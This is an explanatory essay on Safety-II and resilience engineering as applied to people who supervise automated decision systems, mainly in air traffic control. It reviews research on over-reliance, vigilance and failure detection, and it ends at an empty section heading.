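# Safety-II and resilience engineering in the supervision of automated decision systems

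## What are Safety-I, Safety-II and resilience engineering?

Safety-I and Safety-II are two ways of defining safety at work. Under Safety-I, an operation is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and people make it safer by finding and removing the causes of failures. Under Safety-II, an operation is safe when as many things as possible go right, and people make it safer by learning how ordinary work succeeds and supporting what makes it succeed. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, developed the contrast. It grew out of resilience engineering, a field that studies how systems keep working through disturbances, including unexpected ones, and how to build that ability.

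Proponents recommend these ideas to people who supervise automated decision systems, meaning software that selects, recommends or carries out actions in an operation, whether by fixed rules or by machine learning. Such software can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. There is no alarm, procedure or training scenario for such a failure, so whoever is on duty has to notice it and work out what to do. Air traffic control is a good setting for examining whether Safety-II helps them in practice, because controllers have worked with automation for decades and a good deal of the Safety-II literature addresses them directly.

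### What a controller does

An air traffic controller watches the aircraft in a block of airspace and tells their pilots when to climb, descend, turn or wait. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, states in its order for controllers that the system's primary purpose is to prevent collisions. Controllers do this by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart, called separation. *Separation Standards*, a guide from the magazine *Flying*, puts it at 3 to 5 miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. The sideways distance depends on how well the radar can detect aircraft. For a single radar near an airport, the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* requires 3 miles between aircraft less than 40 miles from the antenna and 5 miles between aircraft farther out.

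EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management (ATM), divides the handling of a single overflight into ten functions in *A White Paper on Resilience Engineering for ATM*. An overflight is an aircraft that only passes through the airspace. In the paper's example, controllers in the next sector ask for the aircraft to climb to about 10,000 feet. The controller handling the flight checks its position, plans the climb, coordinates with colleagues, gives the clearance over the radio, marks the flight's strip (a small record of its details) and updates the flight data processing system. Other people and machines supply the radar picture and the weather.

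That flight data processing system is the first automated part. It holds each flight's plan and supplies it to everyone who needs it, so a wrong entry can mislead people some distance away. Other software extends flight paths forward to predict which aircraft will come too close to each other. The last part is the safety nets, which are automatic alerts for when danger is near. *Safety Nets*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the standard ones: Short Term Conflict Alert is for an actual or potential loss of separation, Area Proximity Warning is for an aircraft entering airspace without permission, and Minimum Safe Altitude Warning is for an aircraft too near the ground. According to Europe's ATM Master Plan, the conflict alert runs wherever its member states provide radar services.

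These alerts leave controllers little time. EUROCONTROL's *NETALERT* (2009), a newsletter on safety nets, reports that the French altitude warning gives at least 30 seconds' notice, plus 4 to 8 seconds for the radar track to update. Out of that, the designers allowed the controller 3 seconds to react, assuming the reaction would be a reflex. That is enough time to pass on a warning but hardly enough to consider whether it is right.

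### What supervision means

Supervising an automated system means watching it, judging its output and stepping in when needed. Laws and standards describe this in muddled terms, which Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to clarify by dividing supervision into control and oversight.

They use "control" to mean what people do before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as when an engineer programs a hard limit into the software or an operator shuts it down. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to prevent the next one. Incident reporting and appeals against automated decisions are examples of oversight.

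The distinction between oversight and control is blurred for an air traffic controller. Manheim and Homewood also recognise active oversight, in which a person monitors a system live and either intervenes or repairs what has gone wrong. A controller who watches the output of a conflict detector is doing active oversight, and when she disregards that output and turns an aircraft herself, she is exercising control. They accept this overlap and note that oversight can prevent a failure only if somebody also has the means of control.

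They write that in all oversight "the sine qua non is the ability to detect failures". The supervisor also has to understand the system well enough to recognise a bad output, and have time to act before the harm occurs. Where these conditions are not met, a person in the loop provides what they call a veneer, and they say that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible. Any proposal for better supervision, including Safety-II, has to improve somebody's chances of detecting a failure or acting on it in time.

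### From a Swedish meeting to European air traffic control

Resilience engineering began as a complaint about accident models. For much of the twentieth century safety specialists explained accidents as chains: in H. W. Heinrich's domino model of 1931, one event knocks over the next until somebody gets hurt. Later models added more chains and more kinds of cause, such as fatigue, poor interfaces and bad safety culture. By the early 2000s a group of researchers thought that this line of work had stalled. Fourteen of them met at Söderköping in Sweden in October 2004 for the field's first symposium, and in 2006 Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson brought out its founding book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*. (Leveson later became one of the sharpest critics of Safety-II.)

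EUROCONTROL started a project on the subject in January 2007 and published its resilience white paper in September 2009. The paper uses the example of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Investigators could explain the collision afterwards by a combination of factors, but few people would have found that combination credible beforehand. The paper argues more generally that as air traffic management adds to its many layers of defence, it stops more of the simple accidents, so those that still happen will tend to be odd coincidences, which are hard to list in advance. According to the paper, organisations need resilience to deal with such accidents, meaning the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so keep required operations going "under both expected and unexpected conditions".

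Most of the argument was in place by September 2013, when the terms Safety-I and Safety-II reached air traffic management in a second white paper, EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, which Hollnagel wrote with colleagues in that field. In the same month, EUROCONTROL held a workshop in Dublin called "Why things go right" (EUROCONTROL, *A Systems Perspective on People and Safety*, 2013). A year later, *Systems Thinking for Safety* (Shorrock, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2014) followed with ten principles for "moving toward Safety-II". *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) is a version for health care. More recently, *Safety II White Paper* (Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues, 2024), from the US research organisation MITRE, proposed Safety-II to the FAA as a complement to existing programmes, after the regulator had met its goal of halving the rate of commercial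 aviation deaths.

Proponents wrote all of these. The 2013 paper in particular is an argument about how to think, and it reports no trial comparing controllers or managers who adopted Safety-II with those who did not.

### The contrast, row by row

The core of the 2013 paper is a table with five rows. In shortened wording, with one repair that needs explaining below, it runs:

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
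|---|---|---|
| What "safe" means | Failures are kept to a minimum | Work succeeds as often as it can |
| Management principle | Respond when something happens or a risk becomes unacceptable | Keep trying to anticipate developments and events |
| View of people | Mostly a liability or hazard | A resource that the system needs for flexibility |
| Accident investigation | Identify the causes | Understand how things usually go right, and from there why they occasionally go wrong |
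| Risk assessment | Estimate how likely the failures are | Find the conditions in which variation becomes hard to monitor or control |

Taken literally, the two definitions in the first row are nearly equivalent. If each of a given number of flights ends either well or badly, maximising the number that go well also minimises the number that go badly. The difference is clearer in a longer wording that EUROCONTROL also gives, which defines Safety-II as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. A manager can study that ability on a day when nothing goes wrong, whereas under Safety-I that day yields no data. The paper emphasises this problem. As an operation gets safer, fewer failures remain to count, until at perfect safety nobody can show that a safety programme did anything. SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, had set itself a tenfold improvement in safety,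 and the paper reasonably questions how anyone would measure that by counting how many fewer things go wrong.

The paper describes Safety-I management as "find and fix". Investigators look for the causes of incidents, and engineers remove known hazards or put barriers in front of them. Managers then hold staff to the procedures and check whether the number of runway incursions falls. Calling all this reactive is a little unfair, because people also identify hazards before accidents. The definition of safety the paper quotes from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, includes "a continuing process of hazard identification". Safety-II also involves paying attention to the operation while it is running normally, on the reasoning that problems take less effort to deal with before they have spread. According to the paper, this is hard to do. Managers have clear indicators and known responses when a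 volcanic eruption closes airspace, but small everyday situations develop quickly and give few signs in advance, and these are mostly what a supervisor at a screen faces.

The row about people follows from how each view treats variation. In the health-care version, Hollnagel and colleagues explain that Safety-I regards humans as a hazard mainly because they are the most variable component. Safety-II values that variability. Technical systems work reliably in a stable environment, but the real environment is unstable, so somebody has to absorb the difference. The 2013 paper calls this a buffer function and assigns it to people and organisations. The more a designer of automation treats the operator's habits as noise to remove, the less buffer is left when the software faces a new situation.

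Safety-II changes where an investigation starts. Suppose an aircraft enters a runway without clearance. A Safety-I investigator asks what failed. A Safety-II investigator first asks how crews and controllers normally manage the same crossing, since it has almost certainly gone right many times before and will go right again. She then asks what was different this time.

The last row of the table above corrects the printed version, which describes Safety-I risk assessment in the same words as accident investigation, apparently through a copying error. The corrected entry follows the executive summary, where risk assessment determines how likely adverse outcomes are. Safety-II assessors look for the circumstances in which people can no longer adjust their work. In a control room, they might ask at what traffic level a controller no longer has time to question the software. They can ask this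 even if nobody has anticipated the particular error the software will make.

### Two assumptions and their replacements

According to EUROCONTROL, Safety-I rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can understand a system by taking it apart. Engineers assemble an aircraft from components, so investigators should be able to reverse the process and find the component that failed. Safety managers treat organisations the same way, dividing them into departments and roles, and they divide events into segments along a timeline. The second assumption is bimodality, the idea that each part either works or has failed, perhaps with a few degraded modes in between. Together, these assumptions justify the search for a cause, because if a system consists of separable parts that either work or have failed, an accident must mean that some part has failed.

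Hollnagel and his co-authors accept the second assumption for hardware but reject it for people. A relay either works or has failed, whereas a controller on a busy afternoon talks a little faster, checks a little less, and still gets practically everything right. They also reject the first assumption for organisations, tasks and events. They propose instead that everyday performance always varies and has to, that this variation produces both successes and failures, and that some accidents come from a broken part while others come from several ordinary variations that happen to combine.

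In Safety-II, some outcomes are called emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them from knowledge of the parts. For example, an accident might arise from a combination of a late phone call from the next sector, a crowded radio frequency and an aircraft that climbs more slowly than usual. Each of these conditions is harmless on an ordinary day and leaves no trace an hour later, though an investigator can reconstruct them. Eliminating them one at a time may be impossible, but someone who knows how the work normally goes may still be able to control the circumstances that bring them about.

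The paper also lists assumptions that safety specialists held in the 1970s, including the belief that designers have foreseen every contingency and equipped the system to respond. If that were true, there would be no unanticipated failures to supervise. According to the paper, it was never quite true and is now plainly false, because modern air traffic management is intractable, meaning that it changes before anyone can finish describing it. A 2009 EUROCONTROL paper compared tractable systems to clockwork and intractable ones to teamwork. A chart in that paper places air traffic management on the intractable side, along with health care and financial systems, based on judgement rather than measurement.

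An automated decision system, such as software that predicts conflicts, can run exactly as written and still give bad advice when the traffic is unlike anything its designers had in mind. No part breaks, and no fault light comes on. The 2013 paper's bimodal view of technology, in which it either works or fails, therefore fits these systems about as badly as it fits people. An operator who expects software to be either fine or visibly broken will watch for the wrong signs.

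### One failure in 10,000

The best-known illustration in the 2013 paper is an operation with a 1 in 10,000 probability of failure. In 10,000 events, one should expect a single failure and 9,999 events that go right. Regulators require reports on the failure, agencies investigate it, and databases collect similar failures. Hardly anybody studies the events that go right, and no authority requires anyone to.

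Investigators of a single failure can establish the sequence of events, what each person knew, which equipment malfunctioned and where a barrier would have helped. They cannot tell from that case alone whether anything they found was unusual.

A made-up example shows why that matters. Suppose that in the failed case the controller entered a clearance into the flight data system late. The late entry looks like a cause, and the obvious remedy is a rule against it. But suppose 3,000 of the other 9,999 events also had late entries. Then controllers enter data late about 30% of the time, and only one of those 3,001 late entries ended in failure. They very likely have a reason, such as talking to a pilot first. A strict rule would disrupt a habit that nearly always works, and might leave the real difference undiscovered. If only two of the other 9,999 events had late entries, one late entry in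 three would have ended in failure, and the rule would look sensible. The failed case is identical in both versions. Neither count proves whether late entry contributed, but the first would give a manager a reason to reject the rule and the second a reason to adopt it.

Hollnagel thinks the 9,999 successes are useful for more than comparison. He thinks they include the adjustments people make to keep things going right, which managers can observe and change more easily than rare disasters because they are small and happen daily. EUROCONTROL therefore advises safety managers to choose events to study by frequency rather than severity.

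The arithmetic only partly supports that, because it counts successes without measuring how much each one teaches. On a quiet night, most of the 9,999 may have gone right because nothing tested anybody. The proportion of successes also differs widely between industries. Airlines flew 37.5 million flights in 2012 and had 75 accidents, one for every 500,000 flights. In hospitals, as Hollnagel and colleagues acknowledge, things go wrong for a few per cent of patients and perhaps up to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, there are nine successes for each failure. Neither the successes nor the failures include an example of a failure that nobody has ever seen, so the successes can at best show how a team copes with surprise in general. That ability is part of what the health-care paper means by adaptive capacity, the reserve of time, people, skill and authority that lets a system change course.

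### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Studying ordinary success requires looking at ordinary work, where Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined from work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is the job as designers, managers and procedure writers describe it, under nominal conditions. Work-as-done is what people actually do in a particular place on a particular day. EUROCONTROL traces the faith in work-as-imagined to Frederick Taylor's *Scientific Management* of 1911, which taught managers to break a job into timed steps. If those steps cover the whole job, safety is a matter of making people follow them. Otherwise, people have to fill the gaps, and a safety manager who has only read the procedures does not know how they do it.

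*FRAM & ATM* (2013), a set of slides from a German collaboration of about fifteen air traffic controllers and human-factors experts, illustrates the difference with Düsseldorf airport. The group was working on FRAM, Hollnagel's method for mapping how the functions of an operation affect one another. The slides show the airport's published arrival and departure charts under "work as imagined" and the flight tracks around it on 22 April 2013 under "actually done". Controllers routinely take aircraft off the published routes to space them out or shorten their path, so a gap between the two pictures does not mean that anyone broke a rule.

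Even official rulebooks leave some decisions to the people who follow them. FAA's *Section 1. Introduction*, which opens the order for American air traffic controllers, tells them to "exercise their best judgment" in situations the order does not cover. The order also requires them to provide certain additional services when the work situation permits, and lists traffic volume, frequency congestion, poor radar, workload and more urgent duties as things that may prevent this. The FAA cannot say in advance when those conditions will hold, so controllers decide for themselves many times an hour, and two good controllers will sometimes decide differently.

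Performance variability means these everyday differences in how people work as they adjust to time, traffic, information and each other. EUROCONTROL lists sources ranging from fatigue and lapses of attention to ingenuity, colleagues' expectations, a hot or noisy room and the weather. The adjustments are approximate because nobody has unlimited time or complete information. They are nearly always good enough but occasionally fail, which is why the proponents think that success and failure have the same origin.

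One very common adjustment is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, the subject of a 2009 book by Hollnagel. People and organisations constantly choose between effort spent on preparing an activity and effort spent on carrying it out. A controller who double-checks every flight plan before acting will fall behind the traffic, but one who checks nothing will sooner or later act on a wrong plan. Management makes the same trade-off. For example, SESAR's aim of halving the cost of air traffic management pushes everyone toward efficiency. EUROCONTROL sees even the habit of counting failures as an instance of the trade-off, because a few failures are much easier to count than a great many successes. People who supervise software face it too, because checking each output properly takes time, while accepting outputs unchecked does no harm until one is wrong.

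Performance should vary only within limits. Jean-Marc Flon, head of operations for air traffic control at Paris Charles de Gaulle, writes in EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking for Safety* that performance "must vary to cope with varying demands and conditions", but that the service still has to draw clear lines between what is acceptable and what is not.

### Why Safety-I stays

EUROCONTROL's 2013 white paper describes Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. It holds that most adverse events are still fairly simple, or can be treated as simple without serious consequences. For those events, the familiar Safety-I methods of finding the cause, fixing it and adding a barrier still apply. Safety-II is for the rest, which the paper describes as "a growing number of cases" without giving a figure for how many or how fast. *What Safety-II Isn't*, an essay that answers common misreadings, agrees and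 adds that Safety-II covers every outcome, including accidents, so a manager who collected only good news would be misapplying it.

The white paper concludes that Safety-I methods should be kept for simple events, but elsewhere it states that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". That is hard to reconcile with keeping methods that consist largely of constraints, as critics have argued. The conclusion also assumes that somebody can tell the simple events from the rest. An investigator with months to spare may be able to, but the controller on duty cannot, because when an automated system first does something strange, she does not yet know whether it is a fault that already has a written procedure.

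## Why do people who supervise automation miss its unexpected failures?

Psychologists studied this question well before anyone proposed Safety-II. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London, who studied the operators of industrial plants, published a paper called *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that engineers who automate most of a job tend to leave the operator with the parts that people do worst, and take away the practice that would have helped. Much of the later research tests how far she was right.

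### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a task because they regard the operator as unreliable. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers make mistakes too, and that the operator later has to cope with the ones they build into the design. Engineers can also automate only the work they know how to describe, so the operator is left with the rest, including every situation nobody thought of.

An operator who supervises automation has to watch it and take over when it fails. This requires manual skill, which fades without use, and an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so the work is harder than normal and she is out of practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators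 would not have those skills.

Watching is no easier, because a computer may decide faster than a person can or weigh more information. The operator then cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks reasonable. Engineers may add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

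Most air traffic controllers do more than supervise automation, since they still give the clearances themselves. But conflict detection software already predicts some conflicts for them, and more advanced tools also choose the manoeuvre.

### Four ways to miss a failure

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in a watch, had volunteers follow a pointer as it ticked round a blank dial. They had to press a key when the pointer occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. They missed noticeably more of these double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It happens even to motivated people, and a supervisor who expects nothing to happen is likely to experience it.

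The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists monitoring for rare, unexpected events first among controllers' vulnerabilities. Others include a tendency to see what they expect to see and difficulty projecting flight paths. The report also says controllers are very effective at solving problems, even ones that demand creativity, when they have accurate information that stays in view. Hollnagel's idea of people as a flexible resource depends on this ability, but controllers must notice a problem before they can start solving it.

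Over-reliance means accepting what the automation does without checking it enough, and it can develop without anyone being lazy. Suppose an air traffic controller gets a new conflict detector and at first compares each of its results with the radar picture. Each check takes a few seconds, and week after week she finds no errors, so she checks less and gives the time to other aircraft. This is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off again, and on nearly every day her choice is sensible. Then the detector misses a conflict between two aircraft, and she does nothing because it gave no warning. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and they call following a wrong recommendation an error of commission.

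People who use an unreliable tool often see it fail, which reminds them to check it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites an estimate that people may do worse with an aid than without one when the aid is less than about 70 to 75% reliable. A tool that is right 99.9% of the time is far more useful, but a controller could work with it for months before seeing it fail.

The out-of-the-loop problem can affect even a supervisor who is paying full attention. An air traffic controller who looks for conflicts herself reads altitudes, compares routes and estimates where each aircraft will be in a few minutes. She remembers much of this because she worked it out, which psychologists call the generation effect. If software does the work and displays only the answer, she may know that a conflict has gone without knowing which aircraft were involved or what is behind them.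 She has lost what researchers call situation awareness, which includes noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. When the software fails, she has to rebuild that awareness while the aircraft keep moving. Over months and years, she may also lose some of her skill at finding conflicts.

Automation surprises can happen even when the software has no fault. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described them in a 1997 handbook chapter, *Automation Surprises*. An autopilot has several modes, and the same setting can mean different things in each. It may also change mode by itself, for example on reaching an altitude, and show this only by a few letters on a display. A pilot who overlooks the letters will be wrong about what the autopilot is doing, and will have no reason to suspect it until the aircraft does something odd. In 1992 an Airbus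 A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. One leading explanation was that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, separates elementary failures from systemic ones. In an elementary failure, the automation produces missing or wrong output because of, for example, a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the system as a whole fails even though its parts may be working. Two automatic systems may undo each other's work, or one may hide a failing component, as Bainbridge warned. Software may also run as intended in conditions it was not designed for. Skraaning gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation acted as designed on unreliable input and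 the crews could not control it.

### What happens when a good aid fails

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports the best-known experiments on air traffic control. Experienced, fully qualified controllers monitored simulated traffic under Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and be mainly responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft. In some conditions, software pointed out conflicts to the controllers. In the first experiment the software was reliable, and the controllers performed better and reported less mental work with it than without it.

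In the second experiment, the software made mistakes. Controllers detected one particular conflict better when they worked by hand than when they had the imperfect aid, so some controllers missed a conflict that they would probably have caught without the aid. One conflict in a simulator is a narrow basis for estimating how often this would happen at work, but it does show that qualified controllers can make this error.

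In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to test whether a failure does more damage when the degree of automation is higher. An automated system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The degree of automation is higher when the system does more of these things, or does any of them with less human involvement. The expected result is called the lumberjack effect. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) explains that automation helps while it works and does harm when it fails, and that a higher degree of automation does more harm when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

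Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Their measure runs from −1 for perfectly opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| What the experiments measured | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
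| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation went with better routine performance and a somewhat lighter workload, but worse performance after a breakdown. Performance after a breakdown appeared to suffer much more when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the figure for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the figure for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues recommended that people keep some part in choosing actions wherever a failure would matter.

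People have often treated the −0.90 figure as a design rule, but only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. In the wider evidence on breakdowns, five of nine experiments showed the penalty. The meta-analysis scored Metzger and Parasuraman's study zero on every measure, so the general result does not depend on it. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and none had trained with deliberate automation failures before the test.

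Two recent studies from the University of Western Australia complicate this explanation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic sector with about eight aircraft at a time. Half of the students had software that resolved conflicts by itself. The other half had software that highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and they had to decide which pairs needed action. Each student met 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions. Both kinds of software handled 24 of them and missed the same six.

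Students whose software acted on its own took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed than students who did more of the work by hand. Two airliners flying head-on at a typical speed of 510 knots each would close about 3.4 nautical miles in that time, and the required separation was 5. Doing more of the work by hand made students faster, but it did not reliably change how many of the missed conflicts they dealt with.

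Griffiths and colleagues also paused the simulation every three minutes to have the students rate their workload, fatigue and trust in the software from 1 to 10. The odds that a student would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point her workload rose above her own average, and by a factor of 1.40 for each point of fatigue. Her odds improved when she trusted the software more than usual. An earlier study by the same group had found that rising trust slowed people down, but the new study did not reproduce that result. High trust is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance. A student who has worked out what the software can and cannot do may trust it more and still check it in the right places.

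Boredom is only part of the reason supervisors miss failures. A review of failure-detection research by MITRE researchers describes a 1977 experiment in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with varying amounts of automatic control. Stronger wind gave the pilots more work and made them slower to detect a failure, but detection time did not simply rise with workload across the conditions. More work could keep a supervisor involved, or it could leave her too busy to look for failures.

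The other Australian study used a single failure, which is closer to a surprise than six failures in 90 minutes. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) divided 192 participants into four groups. One had a tool that highlighted conflicts and near misses, one had a tool that resolved conflicts, and two had both. The comparison group had only the resolver, which failed.

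| Tools available | What failed | Misses, compared with the resolver-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighter and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighter and resolver | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | 42 points more |

When the highlighter kept working, it helped participants catch the resolver's mistake, and do so 23.6 seconds faster. When the highlighter failed, they did much worse, even though it had left every decision to them. Bowden and colleagues think the participants had come to depend on the highlighting to know where to look. I would not expect this result from the simple form of the lumberjack effect, which predicts more trouble from the tool that does more.

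The two Australian studies also differ from each other, perhaps because participants who faced six failures could learn from the early ones to look beyond the highlighted aircraft, while those who faced only one had no earlier failure to learn from.

In all these experiments, the participants did not know when the software would fail, but they knew what a conflict looked like and how to resolve one. In Skraaning's terms, the failures were elementary. A controller facing a systemic failure would first have to work out what kind of problem she had, so the results may well be too optimistic about unanticipated failures.

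### Do professionals do better?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that results from students doing simple tasks apply to experts. They tested licensed crews in a simulator of a full nuclear control room. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload and no penalty when something failed. Their doubts had built up over simulator experiments going back to 1997, which they recounted in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

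Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the lumberjack effect within months in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They objected that the study had tested a failure in the plant, where a valve stuck, while the procedure system went on giving sound guidance. A good aid might be expected to help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more of it might help more. The study therefore leaves open whether the crews would have noticed bad guidance, as a supervisor of automation must.

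They also objected that the experiment measured situation awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that the experiment, with eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to reveal a difference, and that it didn't measure routine performance. They also noted that the operators' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

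The objection about the valve seems decisive for this experiment, but it doesn't solve the problem with the meta-analysis. Wickens and colleagues concede that in 2013 they had few studies of real operators in complex settings to draw on, and they say it is still an open question whether the effect carries over to such work.

A 2009 field study of working controllers by Wickens, Stephen Rice and others had a more encouraging result. The researchers examined recorded flight tracks around 495 conflict alerts at American centres that handle cruising aircraft. About 45% of the alerts were false. Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded late. Often a controller had already moved one of the aircraft before the alert sounded. The researchers had expected a "cry wolf" effect, in which people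 who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones.

Those controllers were still separating traffic themselves, with the alert as a backup, so they could check it against their own understanding of the traffic. The study also concerned false alarms, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman tested an aid that failed to warn of a conflict. A controller can dismiss a false alarm by judging something already on the screen, but has to find a conflict unprompted when the alarm is missing.

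Newer tools change which failures air traffic controllers have to catch. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) put 20 professional controllers at the French civil aviation school ENAC through a 24-minute simulation, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at a time. The controllers worked for eight minutes with advanced tools, including a solver that separated aircraft by adjusting their speeds slightly, and for the next eight with roughly the tools controllers use today. Then they got the advanced tools back, but the solver now marked aircraft as dealt with when it had done nothing about the conflict.

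This is a nasty failure because the display gives the controller a reason to look elsewhere. Borghini and colleagues, however, were looking for a link between brain activity and performance. They scored each controller by dividing an expert's rating by the controller's own rating and multiplying by the speed of her response to a pop-up question, so a controller could raise her score by rating herself lower. The score correlated with their brain measures in the 17 controllers whose data they could use, but it doesn't measure how many of the false markings the controllers caught.

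For her doctorate, Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. Writing for allAfrica in August 2026, she said that they reported complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills, and that automation failures added to their workload. Most used workarounds because their systems did not work together. The participants did not trust AI to do their work, yet none of them knew how their own operations already used it, and people cannot supervise a system they do not know is there. The survey does not measure how often controllers miss failures, but it suggests that over-reliance and skill loss are not confined to students in laboratory studies.

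### Two imperfect checkers

A common argument for combining people and software is that each will catch some of what the other misses. Radpour (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* about AI models that look for hazards in scientific laboratories. Other researchers had judged such models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that what matters is how often the person and the model miss the same hazard.

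Take 100 hazards. A person working alone misses 20 of them, and an aid working alone misses 40. When the aid spots a hazard, assume that the person always acts on the warning. The pair then fails only on hazards that both miss. If their misses are independent, the person overlooks 20% of the aid's 40 misses just as she overlooks 20% of everything else:

0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08

The pair misses 8 hazards, compared with 20 for the person alone. A mediocre aid has cut the misses by more than half.

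The calculation depends on independence, and over-reliance destroys it. Suppose the person has got used to looking where the aid points and now overlooks 60% of the hazards that it misses:

0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

Together, the person and the aid miss 24 hazards, four more than the person would miss alone. With these numbers the break-even point is 50%, since 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, which matches the 20 in 100 hazards she would miss alone. The person and the aid can also miss the same hazard without any over-reliance, because a hazard that is hard to see may be hard for both.

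Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but expects human and AI errors to be largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. The Australian highlighter is a reason to doubt this, because it only advised, yet people missed far more when it failed than when the more powerful tool failed. However, Radpour also cites a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, so a second checker can help.

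There is no break-even point if the aid misses fewer hazards than the person would alone. Suppose she would miss 20 hazards in 100 and the aid misses 10. Even if she overlooks all 10, the pair misses half as many as she would alone. Counting total misses would show a clear improvement, but it would not reveal that the supervisor no longer caught any of the aid's failures.

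## How do organisations cope with a failure nobody planned for?

An air traffic controller who notices that her software has gone wrong seldom has to respond alone. Colleagues can take some of her traffic, engineers can look for the fault, and managers can reduce the number of aircraft entering her airspace. Resilience engineering is largely about this wider response. Its theories come mostly from case studies of hospitals, fire services, armies and spaceflight. The failure of the UK's flight-plan processing system on 28 August 2023 is a useful case for testing them because two investigations recorded it almost minute by minute.

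### Hollnagel's four abilities

Hollnagel's working definition of resilience in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* is close to EUROCONTROL's, but specifically includes performing after a major mishap and under continuous stress. He named four abilities that resilience requires: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. He later built a questionnaire, the Resilience Assessment Grid, to score organisations on these abilities.

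To respond to a failure, an organisation needs prepared actions for the events it expects, a way to recognise when one of them has begun, and people and equipment that are free to act. It must also be able to adjust its usual work when an event matches none of its plans.

Monitoring means knowing what to look for in the operation and its surroundings. This requires indicators that change early enough to leave time for a response. For example, a growing number of late radio replies might help a supervisor this afternoon, while a count of last year's collisions would not.

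Anticipating means knowing what to expect further ahead, such as a new kind of traffic or the retirement of experienced staff. Somebody needs time to think about these changes and the authority to spend money preparing for something that may never happen. EUROCONTROL's *Patterns in How People Think and Work* says that readiness for future surprises is very challenging to acquire, and that organisations cannot always find out how resilient they are.

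Learning means knowing what has happened and working differently because of it. Organisations have to choose which events to study, including successes, and give people time to study them.

The abilities depend on one another. People choose indicators based on what they think might go wrong, and they get those ideas from anticipation and past experience. If nobody has imagined a failure, there may be no indicator for it and no prepared response. Hollnagel's list is sensible, but it doesn't explain how an organisation copes when its preparations aren't enough. David Woods has studied that question for much of his career.

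### Woods on running out of room

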